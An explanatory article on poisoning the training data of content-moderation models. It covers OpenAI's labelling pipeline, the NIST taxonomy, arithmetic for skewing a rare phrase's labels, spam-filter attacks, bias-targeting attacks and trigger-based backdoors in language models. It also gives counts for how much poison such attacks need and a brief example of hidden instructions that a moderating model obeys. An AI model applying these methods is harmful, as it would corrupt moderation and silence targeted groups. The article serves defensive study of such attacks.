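# Data poisoning of content-moderation models through public datasets, labels, user reports and telemetry

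## How a moderation model gets its training data and what poisoning is

Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments, images and messages an online service will keep, remove, demote or send to a human reviewer. Large services receive far more material than people can review, so they rely on moderation models, which are classifiers that score content against the service's rules. A moderation model learns its standards from examples, many of which come from people outside the service. These people write the posts, and in many systems they also label or report them, and they leave records of what they viewed, shared and blocked. Data poisoning means deliberately using these contributions to change what the model learns.

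The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### One comment on its way through the pipeline

The comment "Send them all home" under a clip of a football match is probably about the losing team. Under a news report on migration, the same words may break a rule against hateful speech. A moderation model has to learn the difference from its training data.

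In 2022, OpenAI documented in unusual detail how it got the training data for a moderation model. The published version, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023), describes a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The work is now four years old, and the classifier handled text from OpenAI's own products rather than comments on a social network, but the same steps apply to newer models and other platforms.

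A new model has no traffic of its own to learn from, which engineers call the cold-start problem. OpenAI's team started with public text from academic datasets and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and added synthetic examples generated with GPT-3, the company's language model at the time. The people who wrote those web pages or compiled those datasets therefore influenced the first model.

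That first model performed poorly. The team measured performance on production traffic as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the model scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic raised it to 0.621. For hateful content, the three scores were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843. A service that wants a good moderation model therefore needs to train it on text written by strangers.

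When the football comment arrives in live traffic, probably no human at the company will look at it. Annotators can read only a small fraction of what comes in, and reading a random sample would waste their time because some kinds of harmful content are so rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% concerned self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four about self-harm and fewer than two hateful threats.

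OpenAI's team got around this with active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine which samples are labelled for training next. The latest model scored a large random batch of traffic. One procedure then drew samples at random, another drew from those with high scores, and a third selected samples with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In each round of the team's experiment, the model scored 500,000 samples, and about 2,000 of them went to annotators. About 40% of the samples chosen this way violated at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random samples.

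An ambiguous comment about sending people home is much more likely to be selected than "nice goal", even if somebody made it ambiguous on purpose. A person who finds out by trial and error which wordings leave the model unsure could therefore make their text more likely to enter the training set, though this is an inference from the design, not a reported attack. Sheer volume has less effect because the team set sampling weights in proportion to the square root of the number of samples that shared certain metadata. A group with a hundred times as many samples got only ten times the weight.

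An annotator then reads the comment and labels it. OpenAI used external annotators and had internal auditors check their work. Because violations are so rare, an annotator who marks everything as permitted will agree with the auditor almost every time. Markov and colleagues therefore audited, for each category, ten samples that annotators had labelled as violating and ten that the model rated as probably violating. They also periodically split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged examples where the prediction contradicted the label. If more than 30% of an audited portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples. This method catches labels that clash with the rest of the data, but a wrong label repeated consistently across both halves could pass. Many other services also use user reports as labels,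 which lets far more people supply labels than a contracted annotation team would include.

The OpenAI classifier began as a GPT model that had already learned from a large text corpus, and the team then adjusted it on the labelled examples. This training can go wrong even without an attacker. Earlier versions tended to score the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were violations. All 21 came from one published academic test set. The model could learn to associate the phrase itself with hate even if every label was correct.

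The trained model gives the football comment a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as violations. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) count content as a violation if its estimated probability of violating is at least a threshold, τ. They choose τ using a validation set, a separate batch of labelled examples, to meet a target for precision (the share of flagged items that violate), recall (the share of violations that the model catches) or cost.

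Labels therefore matter in the validation set too. Suppose a team wants 90% of flagged comments to be real violations, and somebody has added permitted comments labeled "violation" to the validation set. Measured precision rises, so the team lowers τ to catch more violations. Permitted comments then start to disappear across the whole service, although the model itself has not changed.

Before each release, OpenAI's staff tried by hand to make the new model fail. One problem they found was that the character "#" raised hate scores, probably because many of the hate examples came from academic collections of short tweets. After release, the model removes some comments and leaves others up, which affects what users see and react to, and its scores help determine which comments annotators label next. Its decisions, including the one about the football comment, therefore affect how the next version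 learns.

### Moderation models in 2026

The 2022 classifier inferred a boundary from examples that annotators had labelled according to the rules, without being given the rules themselves. Some newer models are given the rules directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable language models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy text. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model of the same kind, with 9 billion parameters, that runs on a single consumer graphics card. An intermediate group, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "prebaked" safety models, has built-in definitions of unsafe content and includes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese platform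 Xiaohongshu, describes current automated moderation as largely split between rule-guided language models and supervised classifiers.

Training-data poisoning remains a threat even when a moderation model is given the rules, because attackers can still poison a lot of its data.

To begin with, a model has to learn how to apply a policy. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of its safeguard models by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. At Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and trained reviewers then add a few hundred a week. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat conventional training on tens of thousands. This cuts both ways. A stranger will find it much harder to get at a few hundred expert labels than at a scraped dataset, but each of those labels carries more of the load.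 (Meta's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography, follower count and recent posts, all of which the account holder can influence.)

The older classifiers are also still in use. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the larger model examines. If someone poisons a small classifier so that it fails to select a certain kind of post, the larger model may never examine those posts.

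Some moderation models also use labelled examples when they classify a post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares models that work from a written policy with models that also get example posts and their labels in the prompt, ten per label in one setting. Lu and colleagues go further and keep the rules in a library of past cases. Their system finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post, and each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label. Nine planted cases among those 16 would decide the vote, and the library in their evaluation held 40,000 cases, so nine is about 0.02% of it. These cases are not strictly training data, because the model isn't retrained on them, but a corrupted case affects decisions in the same way, and does so immediately. An attacker would still need a way to get cases into the library, which the platform edits itself.

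Language models now do some of the labelling too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model labels sampled content to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. The operators compare the model's labels with the majority view of three people, and repeat the comparison on refreshed test sets. The pipeline uses fewer human labels, but more depends on them because they are the standard for checking the model.

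### Poisoning defined

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. In symbols, let the training set consist of n clean examples and m examples that the attacker has influenced. The poisoning rate is

ε = m / (n + m)

Poisoned examples can be a negligible share of a whole training set but a large share of the examples containing a particular phrase. As noted above, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were violations, or 81%. If somebody added 20 harmless sentences containing the phrase, correctly labelled as permitted, that share would fall to 41%. The added sentences would make up almost half of the examples with the phrase, but less than 0.01% of a training set as large as OpenAI's biggest experimental mixture, which had about 219,000 examples. Whether they would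 change the model's verdict on the phrase would have to be tested.

Training adjusts the model so as to make a sum of errors small:

Σ wᵢ · loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the content of example i, yᵢ is its label, and wᵢ is how heavily it counts. The formula is a simplification, but it separates the three things an attacker can affect: which content enters the training data, which label it gets, and how much weight it has.

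Different people often control the content x and its label y. Someone who posts comments controls x but relies on the annotator to supply a useful y. NIST's taxonomy calls this clean-label poisoning and treats it as a realistic setting, since people who submit material often can't control how others label it. A corrupt annotator controls y but can't choose x. Changing only the labels is called label flipping.

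The weight w gets less attention. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities covers control over training data and limits on control over labels, but has no separate entry for influence over weight. It should have one for moderation, because copies of the same post, a sampling rule that favours some content, or a hundred reports from Sybil accounts (many accounts run by one party) can each make one example count as many. If 100 of 100,000 training examples come from an attacker, the poisoning rate is 0.1%. If each of those 100 counts ten times, they make up about 1% of the total weight.

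### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance until it is unusable. A targeted attack changes the model's decisions only on a few chosen items or on a whole category, such as one dialect or topic. A backdoor makes the model respond to a particular feature, called the trigger, and behave normally when that feature is absent.

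For each aim, an attacker can push the model towards false positives, where it flags permitted content, or false negatives, where it lets violating content through. The cases in the table are hypothetical.

| Aim | More false positives | More false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | Spammers fill their messages with everyday words, so that the model starts to flag ordinary comments. They hope that the service will switch it off. | Bribed annotators pass abuse of every kind as permitted. A harassment network that is active all over the service benefits. |
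| Targeted attack | Fans of one club get a rival's harmless chants labelled as hate, to silence the rival's supporters. | A seller of fake medicine gets advertisements for one product labelled as permitted. |
| Backdoor | The model flags any post with a certain hashtag. Opponents of a protest then encourage the protesters to adopt it. | The model passes any post with a certain rare mark. A propaganda group adds the mark to its own posts. |

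The spam case in the first row has a precedent in the 2008 attack on spam filters. Researchers wrote training "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages.

A targeted attack on a phrase can closely resemble a backdoor, since both tie a decision to a piece of text. A targeted attack concerns content that people would have posted anyway, whereas a backdoor requires somebody to put the trigger into new posts after training. In NIST's terms, a backdoor attacker needs control over both the training data and the data that the finished model receives.

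Availability attacks are also easier to notice than targeted ones, because they make the whole model worse, which usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Targeted attacks are also more useful to most people who want to manipulate a moderation model. The medicine seller, for example, gains nothing if the model fails so badly that the platform replaces it.

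NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because it requires some control over training, and lists only a few documented cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay went offline in 2016 after less than a day of learning from Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to get it misclassified. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often poisoning happens, but in each one the system kept updating itself on data sent by strangers, as does a moderation model that a platform retrains on live traffic.

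### What poisoning is not

Poisoning happens during training and changes the verdicts of the model's next version, including verdicts on posts by people who had nothing to do with the attack. It is most often confused with evasion, which leaves the model unchanged. For example, someone might misspell an insult so that the model misses it, but the model will still catch the next insult that is spelled normally.

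Moderators distinguish evasion from poisoning without using those terms. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in which participants designed an imaginary phone keyboard that warned people about toxic messages. Participants expected determined users to evade it by rewording their insults or sending a voice note instead. One moderator wanted communities to be able to tell the model which flagged phrases were harmless, but realized this would allow poisoning, because "bad actors intentionally providing it bad data" could mark everything they disagreed with as not hateful. The workshops are evidence of what experienced people worry about, not of how often it happens.

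Evasion can become poisoning when a platform trains on its model's verdicts. Suppose a post contains hidden instructions to the language model checking it, and the model follows them and returns "permitted". This is evasion if the platform uses the verdict once, but if it stores the verdict as a label and trains on it, the post becomes a poisoned example.

Some wrong labels are honest mistakes. Annotators get tired, and vague instructions force them to rely on their own judgment. Markov and colleagues still found mislabelled examples after their audits. The training procedure cannot tell a mistake from a malicious label, since both enter the sum of errors in the same form. Random mistakes tend to be scattered across the data, while an attacker will usually concentrate on one slice. But honest data can be lopsided too, as the "all immigrants" examples were, so concentration is a reason to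 investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

Real disagreement about the rules is the hardest thing to separate from poisoning. Friends use words with each other that would be abuse from a stranger, and communities differ over what counts as hateful. Platforms also change their policies. In a dataset of 50,000 posts that Lu and colleagues built, 10,000 received a different label after a policy change, although their content was the same. A fifth of the old labels would therefore look wrong under the new rules, even if every annotator had been honest. To avoid mistaking such changes for poisoning, a platform needs provenance records that show who gave each label, when, and under which version of the policy.

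Even a good record of where labels came from does not always show whether they are poisoned, because poisoning is deliberate by definition and the data do not record anyone's intentions. If several hundred members of a forum mark the same flagged posts as harmless, they may be correcting a model that misunderstands them, or they may be training it to ignore their abuse. The platform can see who sent the labels and that they arrived together, but it still has to read the posts to judge which explanation is more likely.

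## Why a small share of bad examples can change a classifier

A classifier learns how to label comments containing a phrase mainly from the training examples that contain it, however large the rest of the training set is. A handful of added sentences could therefore affect how it handles a phrase like "all immigrants", which had only 21 examples in OpenAI's training data.

### The share within the slice

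Suppose a phrase, such as the name of a neighbourhood or a greeting that one religious community uses, occurs in 200 of 1,000,000 training comments. Annotators labelled 10 of the 200 (5%) as abusive. An attacker then adds 300 harmless comments that contain the phrase but are labelled "abusive". Now 310 of the 500 comments with the phrase (62%) have that label, although the attacker's comments make up only 0.03% of the training set.

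In general, let k be the number of clean examples in the slice, a the number of those labelled as violating, and m the number of poisoned examples labelled as violating. After the attack, the violating share of the slice is

(a + m) / (k + m)

This formula does not include the size of the training set. To push the share above one half, the attacker needs m to exceed k − 2a, which is 180 here. For a word that occurs in 200,000 comments, again with 5% of them abusive, the attacker would need more than 180,000 poisoned examples. For a string that nobody else uses, k is zero, and the share is 100% from the first poisoned example.

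Extra clean data therefore protects a phrase only if the phrase appears in that data. With ten times as much clean data of the same kind, the share would be 400 of 2,300, or 17%, after the attacker added 300 comments. If the extra data were about other subjects, the share would still be 62%.

A classifier doesn't simply read off this share, because it also takes account of the other words in each comment. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, worked out what happens in a simple classifier that gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds the weights up. The strength with which one training example pulls on the weight of a phrase is

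x · (1 − p)

where x is how often the phrase occurs in the example and p is the probability that the model already gives to the example's label. A harmless comment labelled "abusive" might start with p = 0.05, so it pulls with a strength of 0.95. An openly abusive comment containing the same phrase might start with p = 0.95 and pull with a strength of 0.05, a nineteenth as much. The insults in the abusive comment already account for its label. In the harmless comment nothing accounts for it, so training shifts the blame onto whatever the mislabelled comments have in common, which is the phrase.

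The attack barely changes the model's overall accuracy. In the worst case, the poisoned model flags every comment that contains the phrase, including all the innocent ones. If live traffic resembles the original data, this adds at most 190 errors per million comments and lowers accuracy by at most 0.019 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 comments would contain the phrase about twice. For a model that is 95% accurate, random sampling typically moves the score on a test set of that size by about 0.2 points, ten times as much as the attack does.

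Test scores can even favour the poisoned model if the test set comes from the same poisoned source. If the team sets aside a random fifth of its data for testing, about 100 of those comments would contain the phrase: 60 poisoned ones wrongly labelled abusive, 2 that really are abusive, and 38 that are permitted and labelled so. A model that flags all 100 would match 62 of the labels, while a model that judges all 100 correctly would match only 40.

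### The 2008 attacks on a spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) was the first clear demonstration that outsiders could poison a widely used content filter. The attack targeted SpamBayes, a program with more than 700,000 downloads that learns to recognise spam from labelled email. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't freely choose the headers, and the organisation always labels the attacker's emails as spam. Those labels are correct, so the attacker never needs to corrupt a label.

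SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = H · S(w) / (H · S(w) + S · H(w))

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value b:

f(w) = (c · b + N(w) · P(w)) / (c + N(w))

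Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w, and c sets how much evidence is needed to move the score away from the default. To judge a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its most informative words into one number. With its standard settings, it classifies the email as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

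In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, a word occurs in 200 legitimate emails and 10 spam ones. The formula gives it a raw score of 0.05. If an attacker adds 101 emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score rises to 0.35. A rarer word, found in 20 legitimate emails and one spam email, also starts at 0.05, but 101 attack emails containing it raise its score to 0.83.

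Nelson and colleagues pointed out that adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of the other words in it, and that raising a word's score can never make a message look less like spam. An attacker who wants to do general damage should therefore include as many words as possible. In the broad version of the attack, each email contained an entire word list, such as an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups.

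The researchers tested this on a public collection of real email, with 10,000 messages in the training set. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the version with the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings people use. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping a filter with that error rate, and spammers want users to give up their filters.

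The 1% is a share of messages, though, and the attack messages were so long that anyone who looked at email length would have noticed them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so attack text made up about 86% of the words in the training set.

The second attack targeted a single message that the attacker expected the victim to receive. For instance, a dishonest contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid could send the client spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the rival's name and products. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam and diverts the bid when it arrives.

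To measure this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated attackers who guessed part of each target's wording. The clean training set held 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails and only 30% of the words guessed, the verdict changed on 60% of the targets. The 300 emails amount to 6% of the original messages, though the paper prints 16%, which does not match its own counts. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack emails sharply raise the spam scores of correctly guessed words but only slightly lower the scores of missed words, by adding to the total amount of spam without containing those words.

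Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that checks how each message affects the filter's performance on other mail. It caught the broad attack but not the attack on a single message. A check on general performance would also find almost nothing in the slice example.

### Experiments on abuse classifiers

SpamBayes scores every word separately, so it is unusually easy to manipulate. Later researchers attacked neural classifiers, which take context into account. They trained these classifiers on the kind of data moderation models use.

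*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) concentrates wrong labels on one social group. It uses two public datasets. Jigsaw Toxicity has 16,672 comments (27.4% toxic), each with a race attribute (Black or White). Sexist Tweets has 6,883 tweets (17.4% sexist), each with a gender attribute. In each dataset, the attack picks harmless examples associated with the minority group, inserts a trigger word into them, and changes their label to "abusive". It leaves the other group's examples unchanged.

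Liang and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset and attacked three classifiers. The first was built on BERT, an older language model often used for text classification, and the second on HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. The third was a BERT classifier trained with a method for reducing bias between groups. They measured accuracy and two gaps between the groups. The flagging gap is the difference in the share of all comments that the model flags, and the catch gap is the difference in the share of truly abusive comments that it flags. The table gives averages over five runs, before and after the attack, with the gaps in percentage points.

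| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Flagging gap | Catch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Toxicity | BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Jigsaw Toxicity | HateBERT | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Jigsaw Toxicity | BERT with bias reduction | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |
| Sexist Tweets | BERT | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
| Sexist Tweets | HateBERT | 89.6% → 83.9% | 7.3 → 12.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 |
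| Sexist Tweets | BERT with bias reduction | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

After the attack, the classifier trained with bias reduction had the widest flagging gap on both datasets. On Jigsaw Toxicity, its gap grew almost tenfold. A team relying on this training to keep its model fair would have had no protection against the attack, and might have been worse off than with an ordinary classifier.

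A further experiment on Jigsaw Toxicity tested whether it matters which examples the attacker relabels. Relabelling harmless comments from the minority group produced a flagging gap of 11.2 points between groups, compared with 2.7 points for harmless comments from the majority group and 4.7 points when the attacker ignored group. Ignoring group reduced overall accuracy the most, to 65.2%. Targeting the minority group therefore produced a wider gap with a smaller loss of overall accuracy.

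Several limitations weaken these results somewhat. The attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, so a routine check would probably have caught it. The Jigsaw classifiers were also weak before the attack. A program that called every comment harmless would be right 72.6% of the time, about as often as the bias-reduced classifier before the attack. Neither comparison separately measures false positives on harmless comments from one group, which are the harm the attack is designed to cause. Because the researchers also inserted a word into the comments they relabelled, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the labels alone.

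It's also unclear how much of the data the attack poisoned. Liang and colleagues define their poisoning ratio as a share of the harmless comments in the targeted group, not of the whole training set, and they don't state which ratio produced the main results. When they varied the ratio, accuracy fell most at values between about 0.1 and 0.5, so the attacker was relabelling a substantial part of those harmless comments. In their scenario, a rival company plants an employee inside the platform, who might have the access to do this, but someone who only posts comments would not.

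*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack with a much narrower aim and no trigger. The attacker wants the model to pass one particular misogynistic comment. Some training examples already push the model towards the wrong verdict on that comment, perhaps because they use similar words in a permitted way. Enneifer and colleagues call these the comment's "opponents". The attacker finds them and adds copies or paraphrases of them to the training set.

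An exact copy only raises the weight of an existing example. On two datasets, the researchers found that a small fraction of such additions may be enough to change the verdict on a chosen comment, while performance on everything else stayed almost the same. The attack also transferred from one model to another, so an attacker might be able to prepare it on their own model.

The success of such an attack depends heavily on which comment it targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that average success rates over randomly chosen targets hide this, because some items are much easier to poison than others. An attacker who wants to get one specific comment through can't rely on the average, while one who would accept any of a hundred abusive comments can choose the easiest. Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders identify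 and protect the most vulnerable items in advance, since a targeted attack leaves no trace in the overall distribution of the data.

### Language models and the near-constant count

Many moderation models, like OpenAI's 2022 classifier, start from a general language model. Attackers can poison either pretraining, the first training on a huge body of text, or fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples.

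In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned the data used to fine-tune versions of the language model T5. The data came from ten datasets, five for judging sentiment and five for detecting toxicity, with about 500 examples from each. They put poisoned examples into three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets. Every poisoned example contained a trigger phrase, which in most experiments was the name of a film character. In the strongest version of the attack, each was a negative or toxic text labeled positive or harmless. The researchers then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training, nine of which concerned hate speech, identity attacks and similar content. They inserted the trigger phrase into negative or violating texts and counted how many the models judged positive or harmless.

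With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the fine-tuning data, the model misjudged 92.8% of the texts containing the name. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. The researchers could also reverse the attack and make the name count against a text, with a success rate of 81%, so the method can produce false positives as well as false negatives. The attack also worked with a disparaging phrase about an actor, which the model learned to treat as praise.

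The poison also affected tasks for which the attacker had supplied no examples. This matters for moderation because a team might fine-tune one model on many policies and collect the examples for each policy from a different source. Poisoned examples in a poorly guarded dataset about insults could then corrupt decisions about threats.

Wan and colleagues used their formula for a training example's influence on the model to choose which texts to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the misjudgment rate on toxicity tasks was 70.7% when texts were chosen this way and 37.7% when they were chosen at random. On sentiment tasks, random selection worked better. The researchers attribute this difference between the tasks to the greater variety of the toxicity datasets.

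Larger models were easier to poison in these experiments. The version with 3 billion parameters misjudged more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reported a similar pattern for adapters, small add-ons that developers train instead of changing a whole model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 on one with 7 billion.

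The largest study of poisoning during pretraining is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as is usual, so the biggest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

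Every model needed more than 100 documents, and 250 were enough for all of them. Measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The result was nearly the same for both, although the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a fine-tuning experiment that is closer to moderation, because deciding whether to refuse a request is a kind of classification. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

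The slice formula helps to explain why. The trigger was practically absent from the clean data, so k was about zero and the poisoned share of its slice was close to 100% in every model, whatever the size of the training set. Adding clean text could not counteract the poison, because none of that text contained the trigger. The formula does not explain why 100 documents failed, since their share of the slice was just as high. Evidently the model must be trained on the pattern a certain number of times. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many training steps include poison, because packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective.

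*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that could operate other software. The attacker wanted the model to secretly call a tool when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share did, but the attack needed many more of them than in earlier work. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

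In these runs, models learned the backdoor despite the clean data, but the clean data trained them to behave normally without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. A large clean dataset may therefore help the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that was harder to carry out. It was also meant to make a model take harmful actions with tools, but the poison went into pretraining, and the model then went through several further stages of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when the model had 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 documents it did no better. The success rate reached 20%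 or more only when the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The researchers did a single training run at each level, on one model size, so the results are a reason for caution about the 250-document figure but don't establish a new threshold.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, reports an attack in which the share of poisoned examples mattered and their count did not. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. Alone, this comparison is weak evidence against the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, because 2,000 might already be more than enough. But the slice formula gives a reason to expect cases where the share matters. The poison worked best in answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story. If the clean examples include answers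 to similar prompts, they belong to the same slice as the poison and can dilute it.

Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more probably depends on how many clean examples contradict them. No clean examples contain an invented trigger, so the number of poisoned examples is what matters. If the trigger is a phrase people already use, the attacker has to outnumber the honest examples that contain it, which takes more poisoned examples the more common the phrase is.

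### How far the results carry over to moderation

An outsider trying to poison a real moderation model usually has less control than the attackers in these experiments. Liang and colleagues let the attacker change both text and labels, as Wan and colleagues did in their strongest attack. In the slice example, someone who only posts comments would have to get 300 harmless ones labeled "abusive", which is probably harder than writing them.

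The attacker could avoid the problem by writing 300 genuinely abusive comments that all contain the phrase. Honest annotators would label them correctly, and the abusive share of the slice would still be 62%. The platform might remove the comments and ban the accounts but still train on the comments. Nelson and colleagues used the same method with spam. Each comment should have less effect on a model that weighs all the words together, because the insults explain most of the label. Wan and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when it relies on correct labels, though in the opposite direction, with positive texts. With 100 examples, using correct labels reduced the misjudgment rate from 92.8% to 55.6%, and increasing the number to 400 raised it only to 77.6%.

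Getting text into the training set is another obstacle. The researchers placed their poison there directly, and most of them trained on it without filtering. In OpenAI's labelling rounds, annotators saw 0.4% of the samples, so a random draw would include about one of the attacker's 300 comments. A careful attacker could write comments that the selection favours, but would probably still need to post many more than 300. In its summary of the pretraining study, Anthropic similarly says of the 250 documents that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting particular data into a training set, not by the exact number of documents.

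The experiments on abuse classifiers also used small datasets. Liang and colleagues used about 10,000 training comments from Jigsaw Toxicity and 4,100 tweets, and Wan and colleagues used about 5,000 texts, compared with about 219,000 in OpenAI's largest experimental mixture from 2022. By the slice formula, dataset size should matter less than it seems to, as long as the phrase under attack remains rare. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest the same, but they concern a trigger that honest users never write, whereas a rival's slogan or the name of a minority group appears in many honest comments.

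The 250-document experiment does not show how many documents it takes to corrupt a moderation model. Its models learned to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than learning to let one kind of abuse through. The researchers also tested them straight after pretraining, before the further training that would turn them into moderation models. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic further training, and Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. If a gibberish backdoor did survive in a moderation model, the model would return no usable verdict on posts containing the trigger. The effect would then depend on whether the platform publishes posts without a verdict or holds them back.

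The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning has been measured at anywhere from 15 to more than 750, depending on the model, the method and the behaviour the attacker wants. A platform can't infer from these figures how many it would take to change its own model's verdicts, but it can test this. It can count how many clean training examples contain each phrase it most wants to protect, such as the names of religious and ethnic groups, and then add poisoned examples to a copy of its training data to see when the verdicts change.

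## Public datasets and posts collected from the web

An outsider who wants to poison a moderation model through public text first has to get that text into the training data.

Developers train classifiers directly on published collections of comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. They also use unlabelled web text to pretrain the language models that many classifiers are built on. A labelled collection may hold only a few thousand comments, or at most a few million, so a few hundred poisoned ones can affect the classifier. But its compilers usually gather the comments only once, which gives an attacker little time to add any. Developers collect web text repeatedly, and anyone can publish some, but an attacker's text has to get past automatic filters, and later training may undo its effect.

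### Labelled comments and the Perspective service

Much of the research on abusive language builds on data and competitions from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). One collection, which Jigsaw used for a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle, has about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites. Jigsaw's work on toxic comments began in a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. So the examples came mostly from ordinary internet users arguing with each other, and human raters then labelled the comments.

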